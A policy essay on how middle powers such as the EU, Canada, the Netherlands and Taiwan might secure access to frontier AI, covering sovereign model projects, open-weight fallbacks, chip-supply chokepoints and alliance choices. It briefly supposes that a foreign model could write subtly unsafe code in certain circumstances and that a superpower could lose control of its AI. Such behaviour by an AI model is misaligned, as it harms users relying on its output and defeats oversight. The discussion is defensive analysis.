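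He thinks no country could do this alone, because none could raise the money or withstand American pressure. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he expects them to prefer their own arrangements with Washington. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, so that any state that left would lose its share.

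The project would work like a private company, with about 3,000 staff and leaders hired from the top of the field. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere but put them under new management, because Leicht doubts that the best researchers would join firms they think have fallen behind. If all went well, it could release a frontier model about two years after launch.

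Leicht himself raises serious objections to the project. It would need chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government could block the sale. It would also depend on American coding agents until it had built its own, and American developers might refuse to supply a competitor. The US government could retaliate in unrelated areas such as trade or intelligence sharing. Above all, finance ministries would be paying for a speculative venture with no clear customers. Leicht concludes that the project probably won't happen, and he knows that some readers will take his essay as proof that it is impossible. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

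Leicht is equally critical of the compromise of building a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower can no longer study or distil from them, and if it doesn't, buying them is cheaper than imitating them. He told 80,000 Hours that a follower that published its models would also annoy Washington, because anyone, including terrorists, would get each dangerous capability about four months after the Americans did.

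This leaves out a temporary loss of access, which is the case that has actually occurred. In June, foreigners lost access to the best public model for 19 days. A second-best model would not protect a country from years of exclusion, but it would be very useful during an outage. Leicht accepts that a follower has some uses, such as training a model on confidential data, and would encourage one if ordinary economic policy could support it.

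### Would pooling work?

Several proposals would share the cost without committing members to the whole $500 billion. ECFR wants the European Union to start a club of AI middle powers that would do joint research on new approaches, share compute and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Countries outside the EU could use its planned AI "gigafactories" if they helped pay for them and opened their own machines to Europeans. ECFR would leave regulation until later because Japan, India and others have shown little interest in it.

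*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes the bolder claim that middle powers working together can produce frontier models. The Oxford Martin School's summary says that existing, planned and readily achievable compute would probably be enough. Leicht's figures suggest otherwise. The EU has discussed five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each, or about 500,000 in total, which is a sixth of what he thinks a frontier developer needs. The €20 billion that ECFR cites would buy and install only about 240,000 chips at his prices. Either number would still far exceed Mistral's 4,000 and could support a strong second-tier developer.

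Supporters often point to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* argues that size gives AI companies an advantage at every stage, from data to customers. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. European aircraft makers also faced much larger American competitors, and succeeded by joining forces with government help. Leicht likes the financial side of the comparison, because states that carried the early risk would own a valuable company if it succeeded.

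Airbus had much more time to catch up than a new developer of frontier models would have. French and German companies founded it in 1970, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Airbus could enter the market late and still make money because a good airliner sells for decades, whereas a frontier model may be overtaken within months.

The history of aircraft engines is more encouraging. In 1972 the US government refused to let General Electric share the core of a military engine with Snecma, a French state-owned company. It reversed the decision the following year, after President Nixon met President Pompidou, and the resulting engine has powered many Airbus aircraft. A European project can therefore depend on American technology and survive. This precedent may not hold for AI, however, because the US government saw Snecma as a commercial rival and might see a foreign frontier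 model as a security threat.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other popular model. ECFR hopes that cooperation between national research initiatives could lay the foundations for a "CERN for AI". But CERN works slowly. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up in 2008. They can share one site because no government needs a particle accelerator at home, whereas governments would want AI chips at home for confidential work and for the investment. Spreading the chips across many countries makes training harder, because the chips constantly have to exchange results, while putting them all in one place lets the host cut off everyone else's access.

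Control of the result is the hardest problem. CERN publishes its findings, so its members rarely need to argue about who may use them. A coalition could not safely publish a model that was very good at hacking. It would have to decide who could use the model, for what, and whether a member at war could use it against an enemy that the others did not want to provoke. If ten governments all had to approve such a request, and each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of approval would be about 35%. Majority voting would be quicker, but the outvoted members would again be depending on other countries.

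The partners could solve this by giving each member a full copy of the model and enough hardware to run it. The model would be sovereign AI in the strict sense for all of them only if they did so. But ten copies would give spies ten targets, and if each copy had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 40%. A coalition would have to choose between central control, which is safer against theft, and national control, which is why most members would join.

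### When adoption is enough

Adoption is much cheaper because someone else pays to develop the model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that using AI across an economy often matters at least as much as having a slightly better model. It gives examples from farming, shipbuilding and health care, where a near-frontier model is good enough. Leicht and Dean Ball make a similar case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*. Middle powers have working industries and bureaucracies that AI could transform, and by adopting models they avoid spending money on a race they were never going to win.

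A middle power can gain more from a weaker model than the leading country gains from a better one, if it uses the model more widely. In a simple calculation, the national gain is the share of the economy that uses AI multiplied by the rise in output where people use it. If the leader's model raises output by 20% but only a tenth of its economy uses it, the leader gains 2%. If a middle power has a cheaper model that raises output by 10% and 40% of its economy uses it, the middle power gains 4%.

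Now suppose that the best model improves until it doubles output where people use it, while the cheap one raises it by only 15%. At the same adoption rates, the leader gains 10% and the middle power 6%. Better deployment can make up for a small frontier premium but not a very large one. It also helps less in direct contests such as cyber defence, and RUSI makes an exception for some military uses too.

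A middle power could adopt the best American models instead of cheap ones, but it might not be able to get them. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* lists three reasons for American companies and officials to ration access: fear of distillation, fear of misuse and a shortage of computing capacity. Each is a reason to serve trusted American customers first, and all three would probably become more pressing as the models improved. Access would therefore be least certain when the best models had the largest advantage over cheap ones.

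Leicht would prefer middle powers to offer compute in exchange for access. A country would let an American developer build a large data centre quickly, perhaps a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise to release its models there whenever it released them in the United States. At the prices in his moonshot budget, a gigawatt would cost around $50 billion, but he hopes the American companies would pay.

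He advises governments to sign such deals with companies. When Britain negotiated a technology agreement with Washington, the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks. A developer with a valuable data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby for its host. Forethought suggests that middle powers could also buy shares in frontier developers. It notes that wide adoption would make it more expensive for the companies to cut these countries off.

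These arrangements would help mainly with ordinary commercial access. When Leicht discussed them in June, he knew of no deal that contained such a promise. Equal treatment would not have restored Fable that month, because American customers had lost it too. Wide adoption makes a country and a developer depend on each other, but unequally. If a country provides 3% of a developer's revenue and gets most of its AI from that developer, a break between them would hurt the country far more.

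For most countries, refusing to adopt others' frontier models would be worse than depending on them. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, states that limit their use of frontier systems to avoid dependence may fall further behind in productivity, science and military strength. A country can reduce its dependence with smaller losses by making sure its most important services can switch to another model.

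### The hardware for an open-weight fallback

A fallback is useful only if the hardware is already in place. A model has to fit in the chips' memory to run quickly. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro each need about a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of either model and some working space. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need two such servers. GLM-5.3-Flash would fit on two chips.

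Serving many people takes far more hardware. Suppose 10,000 officials and engineers use AI agents at the same time, each agent produces 100 tokens a second, and each server can produce 10,000 tokens a second across all its users. The government would need 100 servers, containing 800 chips. These would cost about $80 million at Leicht's prices and draw around 1.5 megawatts. For a million simultaneous users, the cost would be about $8 billion.

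Suppose that foreign models bring a country $40 billion a year in benefits and that a fallback would preserve 70% of them during an outage. A 19-day outage would cost about $2.1 billion without the fallback and $0.6 billion with it, a saving of $1.5 billion. The $8 billion system would need more than five such outages to pay for itself. The $80 million system would need only one, if its 10,000 users accounted for at least 6% of the benefits. Governments should therefore start with hospitals, power grids, payment systems and network defence.

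As Chatham House points out, a state that runs a model on local hardware still depends on foreign developers for improvements. Nobody can inspect a trillion parameters and be sure that the model will not write subtly unsafe code in certain circumstances. Tests can reduce that risk, and so can keeping two models from different countries, which gives a government a practical reason to use Mistral's model alongside a stronger Chinese one.

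A fallback model needs staff as much as chips. Engineers have to connect it to existing software, check its answers and practise switching to it. If a ministry discovers during an outage that its programs work only with Claude, spare chips will be of little help.

### Other technical routes and safety research

Some researchers hope to reach the frontier more cheaply. ECFR suggests that middle powers work on alternatives to today's language models, including "physical intelligence", which would help robots understand and act in the real world. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative, backed by 30 leading researchers, to attract public and private money for such breakthroughs. The Centre for Future Generations recommends bringing in Canadian, Swiss and British partners.

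Leicht calls these ideas long shots. If a better method exists, he thinks an American company with more compute and more researchers will probably find it first. Even if a European laboratory found it first, American companies could copy it and apply it on a larger scale. The laboratory would keep its lead only if the method needed much less compute or stayed secret for a long time.

But a long shot can be worth funding if it is cheap enough. If five laboratories each received $1 billion and each had an independent 2% chance of finding a competitive method, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded, for a hundredth of the cost of Leicht's project. Such a portfolio is a reasonable addition to a national strategy, but a government that relied on it for security would have about a 90% chance of being left unprotected.

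LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, combines an alternative method with safety research. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in 2025 with about $30 million from private donors, and the Canadian and German governments have since supported it. It aims to build an AI that predicts and explains things without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check whether another AI's planned action is dangerous. Leicht counts LawZero among his long shots. That is fair if the aim is to overtake OpenAI, but a reliable safety check could be valuable even if it weren't the most capable AI.

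Safety research also has more predictable benefits. A country that uses foreign models needs people who can test how the models behave under attack, whether they follow instructions and which tasks they should not be given. Those skills are useful in all four of Carnegie's cases, and a research institute costs millions rather than billions. Closed models are harder to study because the developer decides what outsiders can see and when. A national institute can start studying an open-weight model on the day of release, without anyone's permission.

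## What can middle powers withhold?

A few middle powers make things that American AI companies depend on and cannot quickly get elsewhere. Withholding these products could slow the growth of American AI, but it would not take away the models and chips that already exist, and Washington could often hurt these countries sooner. Winter-Levy and his colleagues still advise governments to look for a chokepoint, a step in the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. They expect a chokepoint to be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers the most.

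### Who holds what

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on machines that print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why they are so hard to copy. To produce the light, a laser fires at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors have to guide it through a vacuum. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser.

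Chipmakers, most of them in Asia, use these machines and Japanese chemicals to make processors. Packaging plants then join each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Using the finished chips also requires data centres, electricity and funding.

| Holder | Share of world supply | Time to replace | Main cost of withholding | Legal power |
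|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: EUV machines | 100% | Probably 5–10 years or more | ASML's sales | Export licences, within EU rules |
| Germany: mirrors for those machines | 100% | Similar | Zeiss's main customer for the mirrors | Weak, because the buyer is in the EU |
| South Korea: high-bandwidth memory | About 80% | 2–3 years for new factories | Part of its largest export industry | Licences for strategic goods |
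| Japan: photoresist | About 90% | Several years for the best grades | Sales to Taiwan and South Korea | Export licences, used in 2019 |
| Gulf states: energy, sites, capital | Small | 1–3 years | Investment and access to chips | Strong over state funds and new sites |
| Canada, Sweden, Finland: energy, sites | Small | 1–3 years | Investment | Permits, partly in local hands |

Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. The shares for photoresist and memory are industry estimates from around 2025. The replacement times are rougher estimates, because nobody has had to replace most of these suppliers quickly.

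A Dutch export ban would be expensive. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, equal to nearly 4% of Dutch economic output, although much of the money goes to suppliers abroad. A ban would also first hurt the chipmakers that buy ASML's EUV machines, such as TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, and would reach OpenAI or Anthropic only through them. It might also be unlawful. A member state can restrict exports for public security, but trade policy otherwise belongs to the EU, and a court might not accept that bargaining over AI models counts as public security.

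Germany has less leverage than Zeiss's mirror monopoly suggests, because it would need Dutch cooperation to withhold the mirrors. Zeiss supplies them to ASML in the Netherlands, and EU governments may not normally restrict exports to one another.

South Korean memory chips may be the tightest constraint in the short run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names memory and packaging, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. But the American company Micron supplies about a fifth of high-bandwidth memory and could expand production. By withholding memory, South Korea would also hurt its own economy, since semiconductors make up about a quarter of its exports. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, describe Seoul's alignment with the United States as a way to build leverage. A government with that strategy is unlikely to start by cutting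 off its ally's supply of memory chips.

Chatham House is more hopeful about energy, which it thinks could become the main limit on AI by 2030 and may give middle powers their greatest leverage. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the power a data centre needs. But many countries are selling energy, so if Finland turned down an American data centre, Sweden could take it.

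A host country has more leverage once the data centre exists, because the owner cannot move the building or the power lines. But that advantage fades, because the owner can put its next generation of chips somewhere else. The host also rarely owns the computing equipment inside. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Taiwan's exposed position

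Taiwan controls the strongest chokepoint but is the least able to use it. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, including nearly all the leading AI processors. TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and Intel could replace some of that output, but matching it would probably take most of a decade.

Taiwan's government has the legal power to restrict chip exports. In September 2025, it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, then suspended them two days later. A similar threat against the United States would hardly be believable, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and on the possibility of American help if China attacks.

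A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop the supply of chips from Taiwan, whatever its government wanted. This gives the United States a reason to defend the island, but also a reason to depend on it less. TSMC has pledged $165 billion for factories and research in Arizona, and each new factory there means that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States a little less. Taiwan slows this shift by requiring TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing methods at home at first.

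### What a halt in new chips would do

Withholding supplies affects the flow of new chips and leaves the existing stock alone. If installed compute normally grows *g*-fold a year, a complete halt leaves the leader after *t* years with this share of what it would otherwise have had:

Share = 1 / *g*^*t*

With *g* = 2.5, the leader still has all its original chips, but after one year it has only 40% of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%.

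The growth rate is approximate. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually do so too. The stock grew faster in the past, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would make the shares 38% and 15%.

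The calculation assumes that the halt is immediate and total, that nobody has hoarded chips, that the leader would otherwise have grown as fast as the world total, and that no chips wear out. Wear matters little at first, because Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, and at 2.5-fold annual growth 84% of the stock is less than two years old.

No middle power, except perhaps Taiwan, could stop AI chip production entirely on its own. The next table compares a total halt with two partial ones. In the South Korean case, Micron still supplies a fifth of the memory that chipmakers would have needed. In the Dutch case, existing factories keep making AI chips at today's rate but cannot expand.

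| What stops | Leader's compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| All new AI chips | 40% of what it would have had | 16% |
| South Korean memory | 52% | 33% |
| New Dutch machines | 77% | 45% |

The real effect of a Dutch ban would probably be smaller, because chipmakers could use machines that now make phone chips to make AI chips. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster than refusing to sell new ones. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that Chinese factories would make fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines there. American, Taiwanese and South Korean factories also need ASML's maintenance.

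The timing of a cut in chip supply can matter more than its size. Suppose the leader would gain a decisive advantage at five times its present effective compute. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, it reaches that level in just under ten months. If the supply of new chips stops today and software keeps improving at the same rate, it takes about 18 months, a delay of eight months. Halting the supply in six months would delay the leader by only three months, halting it in nine months would delay it by two weeks, and halting it after ten months would be too late to cause any delay.

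Software would probably improve more slowly without new chips for experiments, so the delays could be longer. But if a government waits for proof of a takeoff before threatening to withhold supplies, the leader may already have the compute it needs.

### How long does leverage last?

Even a timely threat may work only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that leverage can be a "depreciating asset", because buyers look for other suppliers after the first threat.

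Japan's experience supports this for some products. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korean companies found other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, used for cleaning and etching wafers, and by 2022 South Korea's imports of it from Japan had fallen by more than 80%. South Korea still got most of its photoresist from Japan, because that was much harder to replace. The chemicals had seemed equally indispensable until South Korean companies tried to replace them. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

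China's experience with lithography suggests that the best chokepoints last longer. The Dutch have kept EUV machines from China since 2019, and the chokepoint still works seven years later. Chinese companies responded by buying large numbers of older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. With those, only about 40% of the advanced chips on a wafer are usable, compared with a normal 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. ORF Middle East relays a report from December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, which was not yet commercially viable.

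It has also encouraged competitors. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. American companies would have more money and more willing partners than Chinese companies do, so a Dutch cut-off of the United States might lose its effect sooner.

Leicht concludes that middle powers should bargain early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. But the leader could break an early bargain once it has received the machines or the memory, so the supplier needs some way to enforce it, such as spreading deliveries over several years.

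### American counter-pressure

The United States can respond to a threat to withhold ASML's machines in several ways, starting with cutting off American parts and patents. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer produces the light source in San Diego, and the tools that check wafers for defects come from San Jose. The chips inside the machines are American designs made with American software. Dylan concludes that stopping deliveries would at best ruin both sides, since Washington could keep ASML from building the machines at all.

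American export law also applies to goods made abroad. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if its American content exceeds a set percentage, which Washington can lower to zero. The foreign direct product rule covers products that foreign companies make with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly all advanced chips and chipmaking tools fall under at least one of these rules. So if a middle power tried to sell to China what it withheld from America, Washington could forbid the sale.

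Washington can also retaliate in an unrelated area. In March 2025, Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sold to three American states in a dispute over tariffs. President Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge the next day. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands depend on American military protection, which is worth more to them than any sale of chips or machines.

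Dylan derives three conditions for real leverage from the Dutch case. The leading power must be unable to replace the product easily. Withholding it must hurt the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably neither of the others. A coalition could do better on the third, because its members could compensate any member that Washington punished.

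American pressure also weakens with use. Some of the former officials Dylan interviewed had worried that extending American law to foreign machines would lead allies to design their machines without American components.

### Who moved whom on Dutch lithography?

Washington has gotten most of what it wanted on Dutch export controls. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that in 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. The dispute then moved to DUV machines.

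| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of its own chipmaking tools to China. |
| January 2023 | The Dutch agree in private to limit sales of advanced DUV machines. |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands publishes its controls. |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its law to some older Dutch DUV machines. |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences that had let ASML keep shipping. |
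| September 2024 | The Netherlands brings its rules into line with the American ones. |

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had influence. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which Alan Estevez, the official in charge, called a "down payment" to allies. ASML also gained time to sell to China, whose share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both countries and concluded that this was less significant than it seems. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to work. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was still shipping, they objected, and the Dutch revoked licences. None of the former American officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher rules.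 The main reason they gave was that the Biden administration valued its alliances.

Former American officials may not be the best judges of whether an ally's leverage ever worried them. The case is also limited, because the Dutch were resisting a demand to stop selling to China and never threatened to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese factories. Still, ASML's monopoly did little to protect them from that demand, and it is hard to see why it would have helped them more if they had made such a threat. On this evidence, Washington changed Dutch policy on sales to China, and the Dutch influenced the timing at most.

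In 2026 Congress took up the MATCH Act, which would extend the restrictions to most of the remaining DUV machines. If allies did not adopt matching rules within a few months, the US government would impose its own. The Dutch government rejected this as a violation of its sovereignty. According to a European official cited in *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, the White House answered Brussels' complaint by saying that the bill was Congress's idea.

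By early December, congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the annual defence package, which almost always passes. Eastland reports one concession in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version of the bill had banned servicing them outright. The change would help ASML, whose finance chief had warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. But the American toolmaker Applied Materials depends on China even more than ASML does, so the concession may not be the result of Dutch diplomacy.

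### Leverage through customers and capital

A state without special machines to withhold can still refuse to buy, but the harm to the seller depends on lost revenue rather than the number of users lost. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets by users, yet in November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of a paid plan. Losing those users would have hurt OpenAI's future growth but barely reduced its immediate income.

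A shortage of compute further weakens customers' leverage. Suppose a group of countries provides 20% of a developer's revenue and stops buying. If the capacity they used stands idle, the developer loses the full 20%. If other customers take three-quarters of that capacity at a 10% discount, the developer loses 6.5% of its revenue. A boycott would hurt developers far more in a slump, when they had spare capacity and large debts.

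The European Union has the best legal tool for restricting market access. Its anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, lets it limit foreign companies' services and their access to public contracts when another country tries to coerce a member. A qualified majority of governments must first agree that coercion has taken place. Leicht notes that technology companies long put up with costly regulation because the European market is so large, but that they have recently become less willing to do so.

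Governments can also buy shares in the developers. Abu Dhabi's state-owned fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the Japanese company SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Shares would let a middle power profit from AI that displaced its own industries, but would give it little control. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 1% stake costs $10 billion, and American regulators can keep a foreign government off the board or away from sensitive technology.

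An investor's leverage over a developer lies in the next round of funding, because the investor cannot take back money already spent, and selling the shares just passes them to another owner. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over Anthropic. This leverage is weaker when many other investors want to buy, and the stock market listing that Anthropic is preparing would weaken it further.

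### States that hold no chokepoint

Britain, India, Brazil, Canada and most EU members have nothing in the chip supply chain that could stop American AI development. Britain's best candidate is Arm, but Arm's customers could keep using chip designs they had already licensed. Brazil mines about 90% of the world's niobium, but the metal mainly goes into steel.

Some of these countries could become valuable partners instead. Leicht recommends looking for what will be scarce once intelligence is cheap, such as factories, robots and industrial data. If AI makes every factory more productive, the leading power gains more from allies that have many factories. China's manufacturers have recently produced about 60% more value than America's, but those of America, Germany and Japan together roughly match China's. Leicht thinks Washington might offer protection and access to AI models in return. The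 argument is weaker if AI lets the United States quickly build its own factories and robots.

Canada is an example of how a country might choose. OpenCanada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* proposes that Canada bet on three areas: energy and data centres, quantum technology, and AI safety, including independent tests of whether AI systems do what their makers claim. Banks and governments might rely on Canadian testers, although American developers could refuse them access. The essay also criticises Canada for spreading money over many regions and programmes, which keeps companies small.

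Each of these bets would take years to produce results, and some will fail. Until then, countries without a chokepoint have to rely on allies that hold one or, if they belong to the EU, on its market. A Portuguese minister who wanted to threaten Washington would need the Dutch to risk ASML's business for Portugal, and would presumably have to offer them something in return.

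## Should middle powers side with Washington, with Beijing or with neither?

A country that controls nothing that Washington or Beijing needs can still choose whom to depend on. For most American treaty allies, siding with Washington is the least bad choice as long as they keep a fallback, because they already rely on American forces and Beijing will not provide a substitute. India and the Gulf states can deal with both powers, though they have less freedom to do so in frontier AI than in trade. Most middle powers would gain little by siding with Beijing, since anyone can already download the models that Chinese companies publish.

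### What would alignment buy?

Chatham House sets out the case for committing fully to one superpower. The smaller state joins that superpower's ecosystem, rather than spreading limited money over several partnerships, in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational option for states that face an acute military threat, have limited technical capacity or already have close ties to a superpower.

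Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for access to advanced American models. They could bargain because they had capital, energy and a useful location, so a country with less to offer should expect worse terms.

Siding with either superpower also has drawbacks. The junior partner can do little if the superpower's priorities change, may have to adopt its standards, and loses access to the rival's technology. Chatham House therefore advises governments to get the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and to employ enough engineers to evaluate the foreign systems and replace them if necessary.

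Siding with Washington is a doubtful guarantee of access to the newest models. Washington's order to Anthropic in June made no exception for the Emirates or for any treaty ally. So far, siding with Washington has been a better way to get chips and data centres than to secure access to those models.

China has less to offer an exclusive partner. Leicht argued in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (July 2025) that China was too far behind in compute and models to realistically restrict its exports. Chinese companies still publish many of their models, which a neutral country can use as freely as an ally can. But Beijing can offer money. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that the research group AidData found Chinese official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. This money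 matters more to Indonesia than to Japan. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, friendship with Beijing would become more valuable to both countries.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that expects one superpower to win the race to superintelligence may ally with the likely winner and hope to be treated well. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al.) calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". It works only if four conditions all hold.

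The paper gives no probabilities. The table uses three invented sets, in which each figure is the probability that a condition holds if those above it have already held.

| Condition | Hopeful | Middling | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patron gets superintelligence first | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| It keeps control of its AI | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| It avoids a major war | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| It respects its ally's sovereignty | 90% | 70% | 50% |
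| **All four hold** | **54%** | **27%** | **12%** |

Even on the hopeful guesses, the odds are only slightly better than even. These odds alone don't justify neutrality, because a neutral country would also suffer if a superpower lost control of its AI or started a major war. The comparison below uses the middling column and assumes a 64% chance of avoiding both disasters, whichever superpower leads. An ally does well if its patron wins and respects it (60% × 70%), or if the rival wins and shows mercy, which might have a 20% chance (40% × 20%). Together these come to 50%, or 32% after allowing for the disasters. If either winner would have a 45% chance of respecting a neutral country, neutrality succeeds 29% of the time after the same allowance.

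On these numbers, the wager is a bad bet but slightly better than staying neutral. Neutrality becomes the better choice if the winner would treat neutral states a little more kindly, and nobody has good evidence about how a state with superintelligence would treat its allies or neutral states. Amadori and his co-authors want middle powers to avoid the wager altogether. Their paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the superpowers.

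The fourth condition is a realistic worry. In an interview summarised by Reed, Leicht imagines a dominant power that wants another country's land or a military base there. President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and in January 2025 he refused to rule out using force to get it.

The choice matters less if AI spreads gradually, because a middle power would then keep some economic and military strength of its own and could leave an alliance that no longer served it.

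### Why a promise of access may not last

An ally could try to secure the fourth condition with a treaty, but it would face what political scientists call a commitment problem: a state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because by then nobody will be able to punish it.

Ukraine's experience shows the danger. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Twenty years later, Russia seized Crimea, and Ukraine had no way to get the weapons back.

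A superpower could make a sincere promise about AI and later break it because its interests had changed. Suppose an ally supplies the United States with chips and bases worth $50 billion a year. Looking ten years ahead, the United States values the relationship at $500 billion, so it would not sacrifice it to gain $100 billion by breaking the promise. If superintelligence then provided substitutes for 90% of what the ally supplies, the relationship would be worth only $50 billion, and the United States would gain more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

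However, superintelligence could make the promise cheaper to keep. If American output grew tenfold, an ally's allowance of compute that had cost 1% of output would cost 0.1%. Public opinion and a desire to keep other allies might also restrain Washington. The commitment problem means that an ally can no longer count on being needed, though it doesn't make betrayal likely.

Elections create a milder version of the same problem, even without superintelligence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 close partners import advanced chips freely but limited imports by most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Leicht warns that no country should be too sure of its place under the next such scheme.

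### Forethought's first stage: stay useful, and be able to leave

Forethought's plan is meant to solve the commitment problem by keeping allies strong for as long as possible and then limiting what the winner can do. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, Davidson focuses particularly on Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, but thinks it unclear whether the United States would beat China without help.

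In the first stage, these states support Washington with chips, diplomacy and military help. In return, they demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they must be willing to turn to China, ultimately by selling it the chips and chipmaking equipment they now sell to America. Davidson concedes that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

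The two halves of this stage conflict. Leicht expects a superpower that guards its AI closely to share it only with partners that are indispensable and trustworthy, which means running secure data centres and enforcing export controls. A government that openly prepared to sell lithography machines to China would look untrustworthy to Washington. One reader of Davidson's plan feared that encouraging middle powers to play both sides would "just lead to chaos".

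A threat to turn to Beijing is also hard to believe from the states that could make it. Japan and China dispute the ownership of islands, and Taiwan would probably lose its self-government if it turned to Beijing. The Netherlands is far from China and makes machines that Beijing badly wants, but it depends on NATO, and American law could stop it from selling them.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a milder threat. If Washington restricted its models or chips, a coalition such as India, France and Japan could switch to open-weight models and chips based on RISC-V, a standard that anyone may use. This threat is more credible because no country would have to change sides. It would also worry Washington less, since open-weight models trail the frontier and chips with open designs still have to be made in factories that depend on Dutch and American tools.

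### Data centres, shares and kill switches

Forethought suggests several ways to make the bargain last. The first, which Leicht also favours, is to trade data centres for access. Forethought expects the companies to welcome this, because a developer with data centres abroad has more leverage in disputes with its own government, such as Anthropic's over mass surveillance. But American export law would still apply, so Washington could still cut off access, though it would have more to lose by doing so.

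Forethought also proposes making guaranteed access a condition of buying shares in the developers. A court might enforce that condition in a commercial dispute, but an order from Washington would probably override it. A company that already has superintelligence may also no longer need outside capital, which would leave investors with less leverage to demand access.

The most drastic option is a kill switch, which Davidson credits to the AI Futures Project. Allies would keep supplying chips and would get a means of destroying American data centres, which they could use if Washington withdrew access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

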